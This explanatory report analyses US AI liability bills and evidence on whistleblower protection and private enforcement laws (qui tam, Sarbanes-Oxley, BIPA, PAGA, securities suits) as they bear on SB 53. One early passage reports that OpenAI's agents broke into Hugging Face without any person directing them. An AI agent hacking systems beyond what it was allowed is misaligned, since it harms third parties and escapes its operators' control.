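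Compulsory insurance deals better with the last problem. Keith reports that the congressional panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. An AI version could make more money available to victims, and insurers might charge careless developers more. But the Act also caps what the industry pays, and a similar cap for AI would remove some of the incentive to be careful that the insurance was meant to provide.

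The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a model causes a minor injury in a way that could easily have become a disaster, courts should add punitive damages to reflect that risk. This would give developers a reason to take care before a catastrophe, but juries would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred. Courts also normally award punitive damages only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

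### The House draft and other proposals

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm. The Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360.

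The Hugging Face break-in shows why a third party might need such a law. The federal hacking statute may not help the company, because the statute generally requires intent and no person told OpenAI's agents to break in. Hugging Face could sue for negligence instead, but courts often refuse to award damages for financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged.

A Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals with this gap more directly. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew or should have known that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop the hacking.

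The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Democrat Dick Durbin, is broader. It would create a federal right to bring product liability claims over harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill's text, published by the committee as *AI LEAD Act*, covers both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, and has a section on "unconscionable" contract terms that limit liability.

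Such terms already cause conflict. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract cannot stop an injured outsider from suing the provider, but it may let the provider recover the cost from its customer. The provider would then have less reason to make the model safer, even though usually only the provider can retrain it.

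The CLAIM Act is still a draft, which Trahan has not formally introduced in Congress. Democrats are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability for when they take control of Congress in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They may find some common ground with the Trump administration, since Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible. But both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, so they might not accept a bill that made developers easier to sue.

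## What have older whistleblower laws achieved, and how many claims had merit?

Laws that protect or pay insiders have uncovered a great deal of fraud, and some evidence suggests they have made workplaces safer. Most individual claims under them fail. Nobody knows how many of the failed claims had merit, because an employee can also lose by missing a deadline, working for a company the law doesn't cover, or being unable to prove why her manager fired her.

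### Who exposes corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined who exposed 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. The media accounted for 13%, regulators outside finance for 13%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

The employees' share is much lower than the 40% that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers in other industries, probably because the two figures cover different kinds of fraud. The study also can't include frauds that nobody discovered, and if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, it might list the media as having uncovered the fraud.

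Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often bring qui tam suits because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. In the 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues concluded that these rewards helped to expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. But health care differs from other industries in other ways that may also matter. For instance, a false bill leaves a record that a clerk can copy.

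Exposing fraud also often hurt employees' careers. Of the 17 employees whose later careers the researchers could examine, 14 lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

### Do larger rewards attract weaker cases?

The best evidence comes from *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), which analysed 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three federal appeals court decisions made these suits more lucrative in some regions than in others, because each appeals court sets rules only for the trial courts in its own region. The study compared how suits changed in the regions where they became more lucrative with how they changed elsewhere.

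Larger rewards do not seem to have mainly attracted people with weak cases. The number of suits rose by 6.9%, but the Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, and the shares of suits that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. Employees were also no less likely to raise the problem inside the company before suing.

But settlements are an imperfect measure of a case's quality. In most regions the Justice Department can veto a settlement even in a suit it has declined to join. One of the three decisions removed that power in the western states, which made it easier for a whistleblower and a company to settle on terms that suited them both. Settlements could therefore have become more common there even if the cases had not improved. The department might also have joined more suits just to keep control of how they ended.

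The increase in suits was small too. The average court received about three a year, so a 6.9% increase is roughly one extra suit every five years. The study is good evidence that somewhat larger rewards did not make cases worse, but it can't show what would happen if a legislature introduced large rewards in an industry that had none.

Fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement. In a 2019 version of their research, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos wrote that this raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. By 2021 they had compared regions and rejected the view that larger rewards mainly produce meritless suits. Both statements can be true, since many qui tam suits may be weak even if larger rewards don't make them weaker.

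There is also a theoretical argument for limiting rewards. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, who argue that very large payouts can discourage communication inside a company and so delay fixing problems.

### Did the rewards make up for the losses?

Dey and colleagues also read the court papers of 897 employees who had first complained inside their companies. By the employees' accounts, the company ignored the problem in 60% of cases and opened an investigation in only 6%. It fired the employee in 37% of cases and did not retaliate in about 20%. People who are suing a company have reason to describe it unfavourably, and employees whose companies fixed the problem usually had no reason to sue.

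Whistleblowers' incomes afterwards were up to 8.6% ($6,500 a year) lower than those of similar colleagues. The researchers put the average expected reward at about $140,000, which would cover that loss for more than 20 years. But most whistleblowers receive nothing, and those who are paid wait about four years. The income figure is also an indirect measure, based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so it misses pay cuts among people who didn't move.

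These sums would mean little to an AI researcher who could lose $3 million in equity.

### What do the latest official figures show?

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Morgan Lewis calculates in *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) that the 2025 total is nearly double the average for 2010 to 2023. The government opened 401 investigations.

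Settlements and judgments totaled more than $6.8 billion, including over $5.3 billion from qui tam suits. Most of this money came from suits filed in earlier years, so it is a poor measure of the new suits' quality. Over $5.7 billion of the total involved health care.

The Justice Department estimated in 2011 that it joins about a quarter of qui tam suits. It may decline a suit because the evidence is weak, but also because the sum is small or its lawyers are busy. Blank Rome's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* attributes $3.0 billion of the year's qui tam recoveries to suits the department joined and $2.3 billion to suits it declined.

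The second figure may overstate the success of declined suits. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the annual total includes judgments still under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. The department had declined to join that case, so a single successful appeal could eliminate most of the $2.3 billion.

Recoveries also exclude any fraud that the law prevented. Research by Heemin Lee, described by Chicago Booth, suggests that state qui tam laws and the SEC's reward programme both help deter fraud.

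The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). That is about one award for every 530 tips, but the ratio doesn't measure how many tips had merit. The SEC said two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips. It pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, and most of the 47 awards came from cases that began in earlier years.

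Bad tips still take up staff time. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through all the tips it receives. They argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as the agency rejects them. If false tips often led to penalties, a company would expect penalties whether or not it obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey.

### Does protecting employees make workplaces safer?

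Studies of workplace safety are more relevant to AI than studies of fraud, because the whistleblowers report physical danger and usually earn no reward. The federal regulator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examined more than a million OSHA inspections and found that tips prompted about 22% of them.

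Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, tested whether employees report more when losing a job costs them less. After large increases in unemployment benefits, employees made more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

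This is encouraging evidence that many of the extra complaints had merit, since violations would probably not have risen if most of them had been false. But it concerns people for whom unemployment benefits matter a lot. A few hundred dollars a week would hardly affect whether an engineer earning $400,000 a year files a complaint.

Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, measured injuries, which matter more than complaints. Most American employers can fire workers for almost any reason, but from the 1970s courts in many states began to make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. States adopted the exception at different times, so the researchers could compare injuries before and after. They found that injuries fell substantially,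 and estimate that the exception explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

This is probably the strongest evidence that a right to sue over retaliation can save lives. But some of the effect may have come from compensation claims, which make injuries more expensive for employers even if nobody warns about a hazard. An AI company would rarely face compensation claims from its own staff over a dangerous model, so a similar right for AI workers would lack that part of the effect.

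The federal workplace safety law gives employees much less protection. They cannot take a retaliation claim to court themselves, according to *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints* by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. The group found that OSHA had dismissed more than half of the COVID-related complaints filed up to that point.

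Hellegaard (2016) reports on an experiment by James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault in which vivid assurances of protection from retaliation made people less likely to report misconduct, apparently by reminding them of what could go wrong. SB 53's notice to covered employees might therefore work better if it is worded plainly rather than dramatically.

### Why did so few Sarbanes-Oxley claims succeed?

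When Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, whistleblower advocates thought it would greatly improve employees' chances, and its contributing-factor test does favour employees. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined all of the more than 700 decisions by OSHA investigators and Labor Department judges on claims from roughly the first three years. Moberly also collected OSHA's figures for claims under the nuclear and aviation whistleblower laws.

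| Type of claim | Cases decided | Employee wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA investigation | 361 | 13 | 3.6% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, hearing before a judge | 93 | 6 | 6.5% |
| Nuclear, OSHA investigation | 140 | 4 | 2.9% |
| Aviation, OSHA investigation | 194 | 19 | 9.8% |

By June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). Companies' lawyers said the complaints were weak, while advocates for workers blamed the department.

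Moberly's analysis partly supports the advocates. In two-thirds of OSHA's decisions for employers, and 95% of judges' decisions for employers, the employee lost on a legal point before anyone decided whether the company had punished her for her report. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the filing deadline, which was then only 90 days. Others worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, or had reported fraud that the judge did not consider fraud against shareholders.

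When judges considered why an employee had lost her job, they found for her 56% of the time, although this was only about nine cases. OSHA investigators found for the employee in 11% of such cases. Moberly thinks the investigators misapplied the burden of proof, partly because they had too little money to investigate properly.

Settlements also lower the win rate, because a company is more likely to settle a claim it expects to lose. About 12% of claims settled during OSHA's investigation, as did 18% of those that went to a judge. If settlements count as successes, as they do in OSHA's own count, employees succeeded in 14% of all claims filed with OSHA and 21% of those that went to a judge. However, a company may also settle a baseless claim for a small sum to avoid bad publicity.

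Many employees withdrew their claims. Some seem to have had no case, but of those who withdrew while their case was before a judge, nearly half said they were taking the claim to federal court instead.

A win rate can understate how many claims had merit. Suppose 100 employees file claims, and companies punished 40 of them for protected reports. Of those 40, 15 settle, ten lose because they missed the deadline, ten lose because they cannot get the documents that would prove the manager's reasons, and five win. The other 60 have no valid claim and lose. The official record would show five wins in 85 decided cases, or about 6%, although 40% of the original claims had merit.

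The same record could result if only five of the 100 claims had merit, so a low win rate doesn't show that most claims were good either. Moberly concludes that his data cannot show how many had merit. To find out, someone would have to investigate a random sample of claims, including those that settled or failed on a technicality.

Employees would probably do better today. Congress has doubled the deadline for filing Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to 180 days, and the Supreme Court has ruled for employees on contractors and retaliatory intent. But S. 1792 would probably give AI whistleblowers only the old 90 days to file, and would send their complaints to OSHA first. The Department of Labor (2026) lists well over a dozen fields in which OSHA already enforces whistleblower laws, including food safety, pipelines and tax, so its investigators are unlikely to know much about AI.

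### What can 30 famous whistleblowers teach an AI whistleblower office?

Beri and Baker wanted to help governments design an office that would receive and investigate tips about AI companies. They randomly chose 30 cases from public lists, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work. They give many results as ranges because some facts were unavailable.

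At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and most of these were mid-level employees or executives. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have had a moral motive. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27% had a financial incentive. These mixed motives are relevant to concerns about opportunistic claims, because a disgruntled employee may still be telling the truth. However, whistleblowers and reporters both have reason to emphasise noble motives, which Beri and Baker tried to correct for by comparing several accounts of each case.

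Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. About half suffered lasting harm to their careers, but the effect was positive for at least 17%.

The study's sample contains only whistleblowers whose reports succeeded and became well known. It probably overstates how often companies retaliate, because a whistleblower whose company thanked her and fixed the problem rarely becomes famous. The sample also leaves out people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, although the researchers looked for information about the whistleblowers' colleagues who had done so.

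Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. The table covers the main ones, and the last column is a judgement about how far the 30 cases support each.

| Recommendation | What the cases show | Support from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ban retaliation | Most whistleblowers suffered it, and at least 43% had feared it | Fairly strong |
| Give the office enough staff and build trust in it | At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report | Fairly strong |
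| Pay whistleblowers a share of penalties | Money played a part in 27% of cases, but only four people used a legal process that could have paid them | Weak |
| Allow anonymous tips | Four people sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified | Weak |
| Offer witness protection after violent threats | Four people received death threats | Weak for AI, where such threats may be much rarer |

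A recommendation can be right even if this evidence supports it only weakly. Few famous whistleblowers could have been anonymous, and Beri and Baker base their advice about rewards on experiments and economic theory. They acknowledge that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether payment weakens people's moral motivation.

Beri and Baker also suggest that the office could include advisers who help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a rule. This seems especially useful for AI. The junior researcher who misread a chart, for example, could have asked an adviser before he reported his concern.

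### How close are nuclear power and aviation to AI?

Nuclear power and aviation are the nearest precedents, because a single failure can kill many people and insiders often notice it first. Their federal whistleblower laws mainly cover reports of violations, but the safety rules in both industries are so detailed that an employee can usually describe a danger as a breach of one.

Even so, few employees in Moberly's figures won. A retaliation claim can fail even when the employee's safety report was sound, as happened to John Barnett, one of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers. Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing, complained to the Labor Department in 2017 that the company had punished him for reporting defects in the production of its 787 aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration confirmed one of his concerns, that Boeing had lost track of dozens of faulty parts, but OSHA found for Boeing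 on the retaliation claim. Barnett appealed and was still waiting for a judge to hear the case when he died in March 2024.

Another of the 30, Walter Tamosaitis, had more success. He was an engineer on a plant for treating nuclear waste at Hanford, in Washington State, and lost his post in 2010 after warning that its design could allow explosive gas to build up. His employer paid $4.1 million in 2015 to settle his retaliation suit. The next year, two contractors paid $125 million to settle a qui tam suit that he and two colleagues had brought over substandard work at the plant. Neither settlement included an admission of wrongdoing. The qui tam suit was possible only because the government was paying for the plant, so an AI developer that sells mainly to the public would not be open to the same kind of suit.

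Aviation workers can also report hazards without accusing their employer. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and others have sent confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes lessons for the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. This works partly because NASA does not regulate airlines, so people can trust it with their mistakes. AI has no reporting system with a similar record.

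The largest difference is in the standards. An inspector can decide whether an aircraft part is faulty by comparing it with its approved design. There is no comparable standard for how much a model may help with a pathogen experiment, so competent researchers could disagree about whether the help is "expert-level". Beri and Baker similarly note that an employee may find it hard to tell whether a system is high-risk before anyone has used it.

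Some AI reports are closer to Barnett's. An investigator can use records to check whether a company skipped a promised test, without having to judge how dangerous the model is. The experience of nuclear power and aviation is therefore a better guide to reports that a company broke a promise than to reports that a model is dangerous.

Regulators in the older industries also have more ways to check a report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating U.S. nuclear power plant, so an official can often look at the equipment within a day. A state attorney general who receives a warning about an AI model may have to hire an expert and issue a subpoena before checking it, and the company may have released the model by then.

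It would also be harder to tell whether AI whistleblower laws were working. Johnson and colleagues could study the effect of legal protection because workplace injuries are common and states record them. Many years could pass without an AI catastrophe, whether or not a law had prevented one. Researchers would have to count something else, such as confirmed violations or dangerous releases that a company cancelled after a warning.

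## What happened when other laws let private plaintiffs enforce them?

Retaliation laws let workers sue over what an employer did to them. Critics of private enforcement worry more about laws that let people sue over the violation itself, and they often cite Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, California's Private Attorneys General Act and federal securities law. Supporters cite them too, because private suits under all three have made large companies pay for conduct that regulators often left alone.

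### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to get written consent before it collects a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan. If it doesn't, that person can sue for up to $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

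Few people sued under BIPA at first, and plaintiffs filed fewer than 60 suits in 2017. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled on a mother's suit against the Six Flags amusement parks for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The court said she didn't have to show that this had harmed him. From 2019 to 2024, plaintiffs filed more than 300 class actions every year, according to Legal Newsline (2026). Most were against employers whose time clocks scanned workers' fingerprints.

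A second ruling multiplied the amount that plaintiffs could claim. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the law each time it scans someone without consent, not only the first time. Reginald Clay alleged that Union Pacific Railroad had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The table shows the most that he, and a group of 200 workers with the same number of scans each, could have claimed.

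| | One worker | 200 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent, counting every scan | $1.5 million | $300 million |
| Negligent, counting each person once | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Reckless or intentional, counting every scan | $7.5 million | $1.5 billion |
| Reckless or intentional, counting each person once | $5,000 | $1 million |

Courts can award less than the maximum damages, but the maximum still affects settlements. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe its workers $17 billion and later settled for about $9.4 million. Defence lawyers complain in Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* that plaintiffs used the threat of ruinous damages to inflate their demands.

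In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, however many times the company scanned the same finger. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois decided Clay's case in April 2026 and applied the limit to suits filed before the amendment. State courts don't have to follow that decision, as the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026) points out, so some people with earlier suits may still argue for damages per scan.

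New class actions fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, and settlements fell from $206 million to $136.6 million, according to Legal Newsline. The timing suggests that the multiplied damages had attracted many of the suits. But employers had also had several years to fix their consent forms, so fewer of them may have been easy to sue.

The decline may not last. Pierson's *Illinois' Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth* reports a surge of new suits against companies including Microsoft and Walmart. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) lists at least a dozen cases against AI companies, including the makers of music generators and a meeting note-taker. In October a proposed class action accused Elon Musk's AI company of illegally storing face data from photos that people asked its Grok chatbot to edit, according to Law360's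 *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*.

#### Who got the money, and did companies change?

In the best-known BIPA settlement, Facebook paid $650 million over a feature that recognised faces in users' photos. About 1.6 million people received at least $345 each, and the judge awarded their lawyers $97.5 million. Other settlements have paid much less per person. Squire Patton Boggs' *2025 Year-In-Review* describes one for $8.75 million that covered about 660,000 students, or roughly $13 each before legal fees.

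Evidence that the law changed companies' conduct comes mainly from individual cases. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, nine months after the judge approved the settlement. It said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the suit was probably only one of its reasons. Some companies have avoided the law by keeping products out of Illinois, as Sony does with its robot dog.

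The clearest change came from a suit that sought no damages. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition database from photos on the internet, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop offering the database to most private businesses in the United States. A separate class action sought damages, but Clearview could not afford a large payment. Under a settlement approved in 2025, the people in its database are instead to receive the value of a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million, and they will receive more if its value rises.

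### California's Private Attorneys General Act

California passed the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) in 2004 because the state had too few staff to enforce its labour laws. An employee can sue on the state's behalf for penalties that otherwise only the state could collect, much as in a qui tam suit. The state keeps 65% of the penalties and the affected employees share the rest.

The standard penalty is $100 per employee per pay period. An employer that denies 500 workers proper meal breaks for a year could owe $1.3 million if it pays them every two weeks. An employer that loses must also pay the employee's legal fees.

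Before suing, an employee must send a notice to the employer and to the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency, which can investigate the case itself. Employees sent 11 notices in 2006 and about 9,981 in 2025, according to a video summary by the law firm Duane Morris. The firm links the largest jumps to changes in arbitration law. Employers can often use arbitration agreements to block class actions, but they have a harder time blocking a suit that an employee brings on the state's behalf.

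#### Evidence of misuse

The agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons in Support of Proposed Regulatory Action* (2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of misuse. Five law firms filed 24% of the 8,846 notices in the year to June 2025, and one lawyer filed 597. Many notices repeated the same general accusations with few facts about the employee concerned.

One firm filed 230 notices but reported only 10 lawsuits, and another filed 222 and reported five. The agency infers that such firms use notices as leverage to get a quick settlement for one employee, plus legal fees. In that case the state might collect nothing, and the other employees would get nothing. The true number of lawsuits could be higher, because some firms may not have told the agency about every lawsuit, although the law requires them to.

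When the agency ordered lawyers to correct 178 defective notices, the lawyers dropped about a quarter of them. This is rare direct evidence of how seriously lawyers took their own claims. But the agency chose notices with obvious defects, so lawyers would probably drop a smaller share of all notices, and a badly written notice can still describe a real violation.

PAGA has also produced results that matter to whistleblowers. Google workers used it to challenge confidentiality rules that they said stopped them from, among other things, reporting safety problems. Google settled for $27 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023). The lawyers received $9 million, the state received about $13 million, and 96,939 employees received between $20 and $79 each. The agency told the court that the suit had led Google to change its policies.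 No individual worker would have spent seven years in court for $79, so the policies might well have survived without a law like PAGA.

#### The 2024 reform

Business groups withdrew a November 2024 ballot measure to repeal PAGA after the legislature agreed to amend the act. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2288* (2024) generally lets employees sue only over violations they suffered themselves. An employer usually pays no more than 15% of the penalty if it took all reasonable steps to obey the law before it received a notice, and no more than 30% if it takes those steps within 60 days afterwards. The bill also raised the employees' share of penalties from 25% to 35%.

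CalChamber's *PAGA Reform 2024* (2025) reports that four law firms that represent employers have seen faster settlements since the reform, and more companies fixing problems in advance. These firms have an interest in praising a reform their clients wanted, but the caps give employers a strong reason to check their payrolls.

The number of PAGA notices has changed little since the reform. Employees filed 8,762 in the year to June 2026, compared with 9,437 in the year before the reform, according to Mondaq's *The 2025 To 2026 PAGA Trend Update* (2026). The drop overstates the change, because lawyers raised the earlier total by rushing to file in June 2024 to keep the old rules. Settlement values in a sample of cases also showed no clear change.

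In November 2026 the agency adopted PAGA's first regulations, which still need approval from another state office. Legal 500's *What The California LWDA’s Modified PAGA Regulations Mean For Employers* (2026) says that each notice will have to include facts specific to the employee, and that the employee or a lawyer must certify that the claims have support. Lawyers who file at least 100 notices a year and firms that file at least 200 will face extra rules.

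### Could employees use PAGA to enforce SB 53?

No court seems to have decided whether PAGA covers SB 53's whistleblower sections. An employee could not use PAGA to collect SB 53's penalties for safety violations, because PAGA applies only to the Labor Code and those penalties are in the Business and Professions Code.

SB 53's bans on retaliation and on contracts that silence covered employees are in the Labor Code. The amended PAGA sets a penalty for violating "all provisions of this code" that lack their own penalty, and SB 53's main whistleblower section, 1107.1, has none. According to the text on FindLaw, that section also preserves "remedies or penalties available under all other laws of this state". Employees therefore have a good argument that PAGA applies.

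PAGA's list of Labor Code sections includes the general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, but omits section 1107.1, as Counsel Stack's *California § 2699.5* shows. A company could raise this as an objection, but it is a weak one because the list determines which notice procedure an employee must follow, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2699.3* sets out a separate procedure for provisions that are not on it.

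The company would have a better argument about the legislature's intent. SB 53 gives covered employees their own right to sue and describes what a court can order, so the legislature may have thought those remedies were enough. But a judge would have to reconcile that view with the sentence preserving other penalties.

PAGA also excludes violations of any "posting, notice, agency reporting, or filing requirement", with exceptions for payroll and injury reports. Employees therefore could not use it against a company that failed to tell them about their rights under SB 53. It is less clear whether they could use it against a company with no anonymous reporting channel. The company might argue that the required monthly updates are a kind of notice, but that description does not fit the channel itself.

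Even if PAGA applies, it would add little to a single retaliation case. Firing one researcher might bring a penalty of $50 or $100. A contract that illegally silences many people is different. If 200 covered employees worked under such a contract for a year and were paid every two weeks, the standard penalty would be

*200 employees × 26 pay periods × $100 = $520,000*

The state would get $338,000 and each employee $910. If the company took all reasonable steps to comply within 60 days of the notice, it would owe at most $156,000. If it also fully corrected the violation, it might owe nothing.

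These are small sums for a large AI company, but the amended act also lets a court order the company to stop the violation. An employee who had not been punished could challenge a contract that kept her colleagues quiet, as the Google workers did. She might also keep part of the case out of private arbitration. Legal 500 reports that one California appeals court has let employees bring PAGA claims for their colleagues without bringing one for themselves, which can leave no individual claim to send to an arbitrator.

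### Securities class actions

Investors often sue as a group when a company's share price falls after bad news. According to Alston & Bird (2026), they filed 118 such cases in federal court in the first half of 2026, a faster pace than in any recent year, and a record number involved AI. Many AI-related suits concern exaggerated claims about products or profits, so the total is a poor measure of safety.

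Securities class actions had a poor reputation by the early 1990s. In *Do the Merits Matter?* (1991), the law professor Janet Cooper Alexander studied a small group of computer companies that had first sold shares in 1983 and were later sued. She found that most of the cases settled for about a quarter of the damages at stake, apparently regardless of how strong they were. Lawyers have little reason to look for strong cases if weak ones earn them the same amount.

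Congress responded in 1995 with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, overriding President Clinton's veto. The act usually requires investors to produce specific facts that create a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness before they can demand company documents. It also protects many forecasts if the company includes meaningful warnings, and it favours the investor with the largest loss to lead the case, so that lawyers cannot simply recruit a client with a few shares.

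The reform seems to have removed some good cases along with bad ones. In *Do the Merits Matter More?* (2007), Marilyn Johnson, Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that suits against computer companies became more closely associated with signs of fraud after the reform, such as companies correcting their accounts or insiders selling shares. But Stephen Choi, in *Do the Merits Matter Less After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act?* (2007), found that lawyers also became less likely to bring the sort of case that would once have succeeded without such public evidence at the start. A lie about an AI safety test could easily leave no public evidence either.

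Plaintiffs still brought weak suits. In *Attracting the Sharks* (2023), Elisabeth Kempf and Oliver Spalt found that companies with valuable innovations were especially likely to face low-quality class actions. One likely reason is that innovative companies have high share prices that depend on uncertain products. If a company worth $1 trillion loses 5% of its value after a failed launch, its shareholders lose $50 billion, and even a small chance of recovering part of that is worth a lawyer's time. But Kempf and Spalt judged quality largely by how the suits ended, and a court can dismiss an honest claim because the investors could not see the documents they needed.

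Money from securities fraud suits goes, after legal fees, to people who bought shares during the alleged deception. The company or its insurer usually pays, so current shareholders bear much of the cost and the executives who made the statements rarely do. This weakens the suits as a deterrent. Companies have also added long lists of risks to their forecasts to gain the protection of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, but these warnings don't reduce the risks themselves.

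### Which features go with abuse?

The table compares the three laws with the provisions that protect AI employees from retaliation, including the pending federal bill, S. 1792.

| Feature | BIPA | PAGA | Securities class actions | AI retaliation provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment without proof of harm | Yes | Yes, though most goes to the state | No | No; the employee must have suffered retaliation |
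| Sums that multiply | By scan until 2024, now by person | By employee and pay period | By number of shares | Only double back pay, in S. 1792 |
| One suit can cover thousands of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| One-way fee shifting | Yes | Yes | No; lawyers take a share of the recovery | Mostly |
| Vague duties | No | Mostly not | Yes | Partly |

The combination of fixed payments and multiplication seems to do the most damage. BIPA offers the best evidence. The legislature removed most of the multiplication but left the consent rules alone, and filings fell by 65% in a year. PAGA's reform cut penalties mainly for employers who try to comply, left the basic formula in place, and had little effect on filings. Both examples are consistent with this explanation, but two are too few to prove it.

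Vagueness matters less than critics of AI laws tend to assume. BIPA's duties are precise, which made it easy to sue, since a lawyer only had to find a company that used a biometric time clock without a consent form. Precise rules help honest companies know what to do, but they also make trivial breaches easy to find. Securities law is less precise, so lawyers and companies can argue for years over whether a statement was misleading, and both may prefer to settle.

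AI retaliation provisions have some of that vagueness. A company and an employee could reasonably disagree about whether a danger was "specific and substantial", and the company would have to pay its own lawyers to argue about it even if it won. One-way fee shifting adds to the pressure on the company, which may owe both sides' legal costs if it fights and loses. But federal civil rights laws have used a similar rule for decades, generally making a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees only if the claim was frivolous or baseless. New York's whistleblower statute does much the same. This discourages employees from bringing hopeless cases without making them risk bankruptcy over reasonable ones.

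Retaliation provisions don't let a few law firms file hundreds of nearly identical claims, as some other laws did, because each case needs a particular employee who was punished for making a report. A lawyer also cannot turn one dismissal into 1,500 violations. The main exception is the ban on contracts that silence staff. If PAGA covers that ban, one employee could sue on behalf of everyone who signed such a contract, although the 2024 caps on penalties and the small number of covered employees would limit the total.

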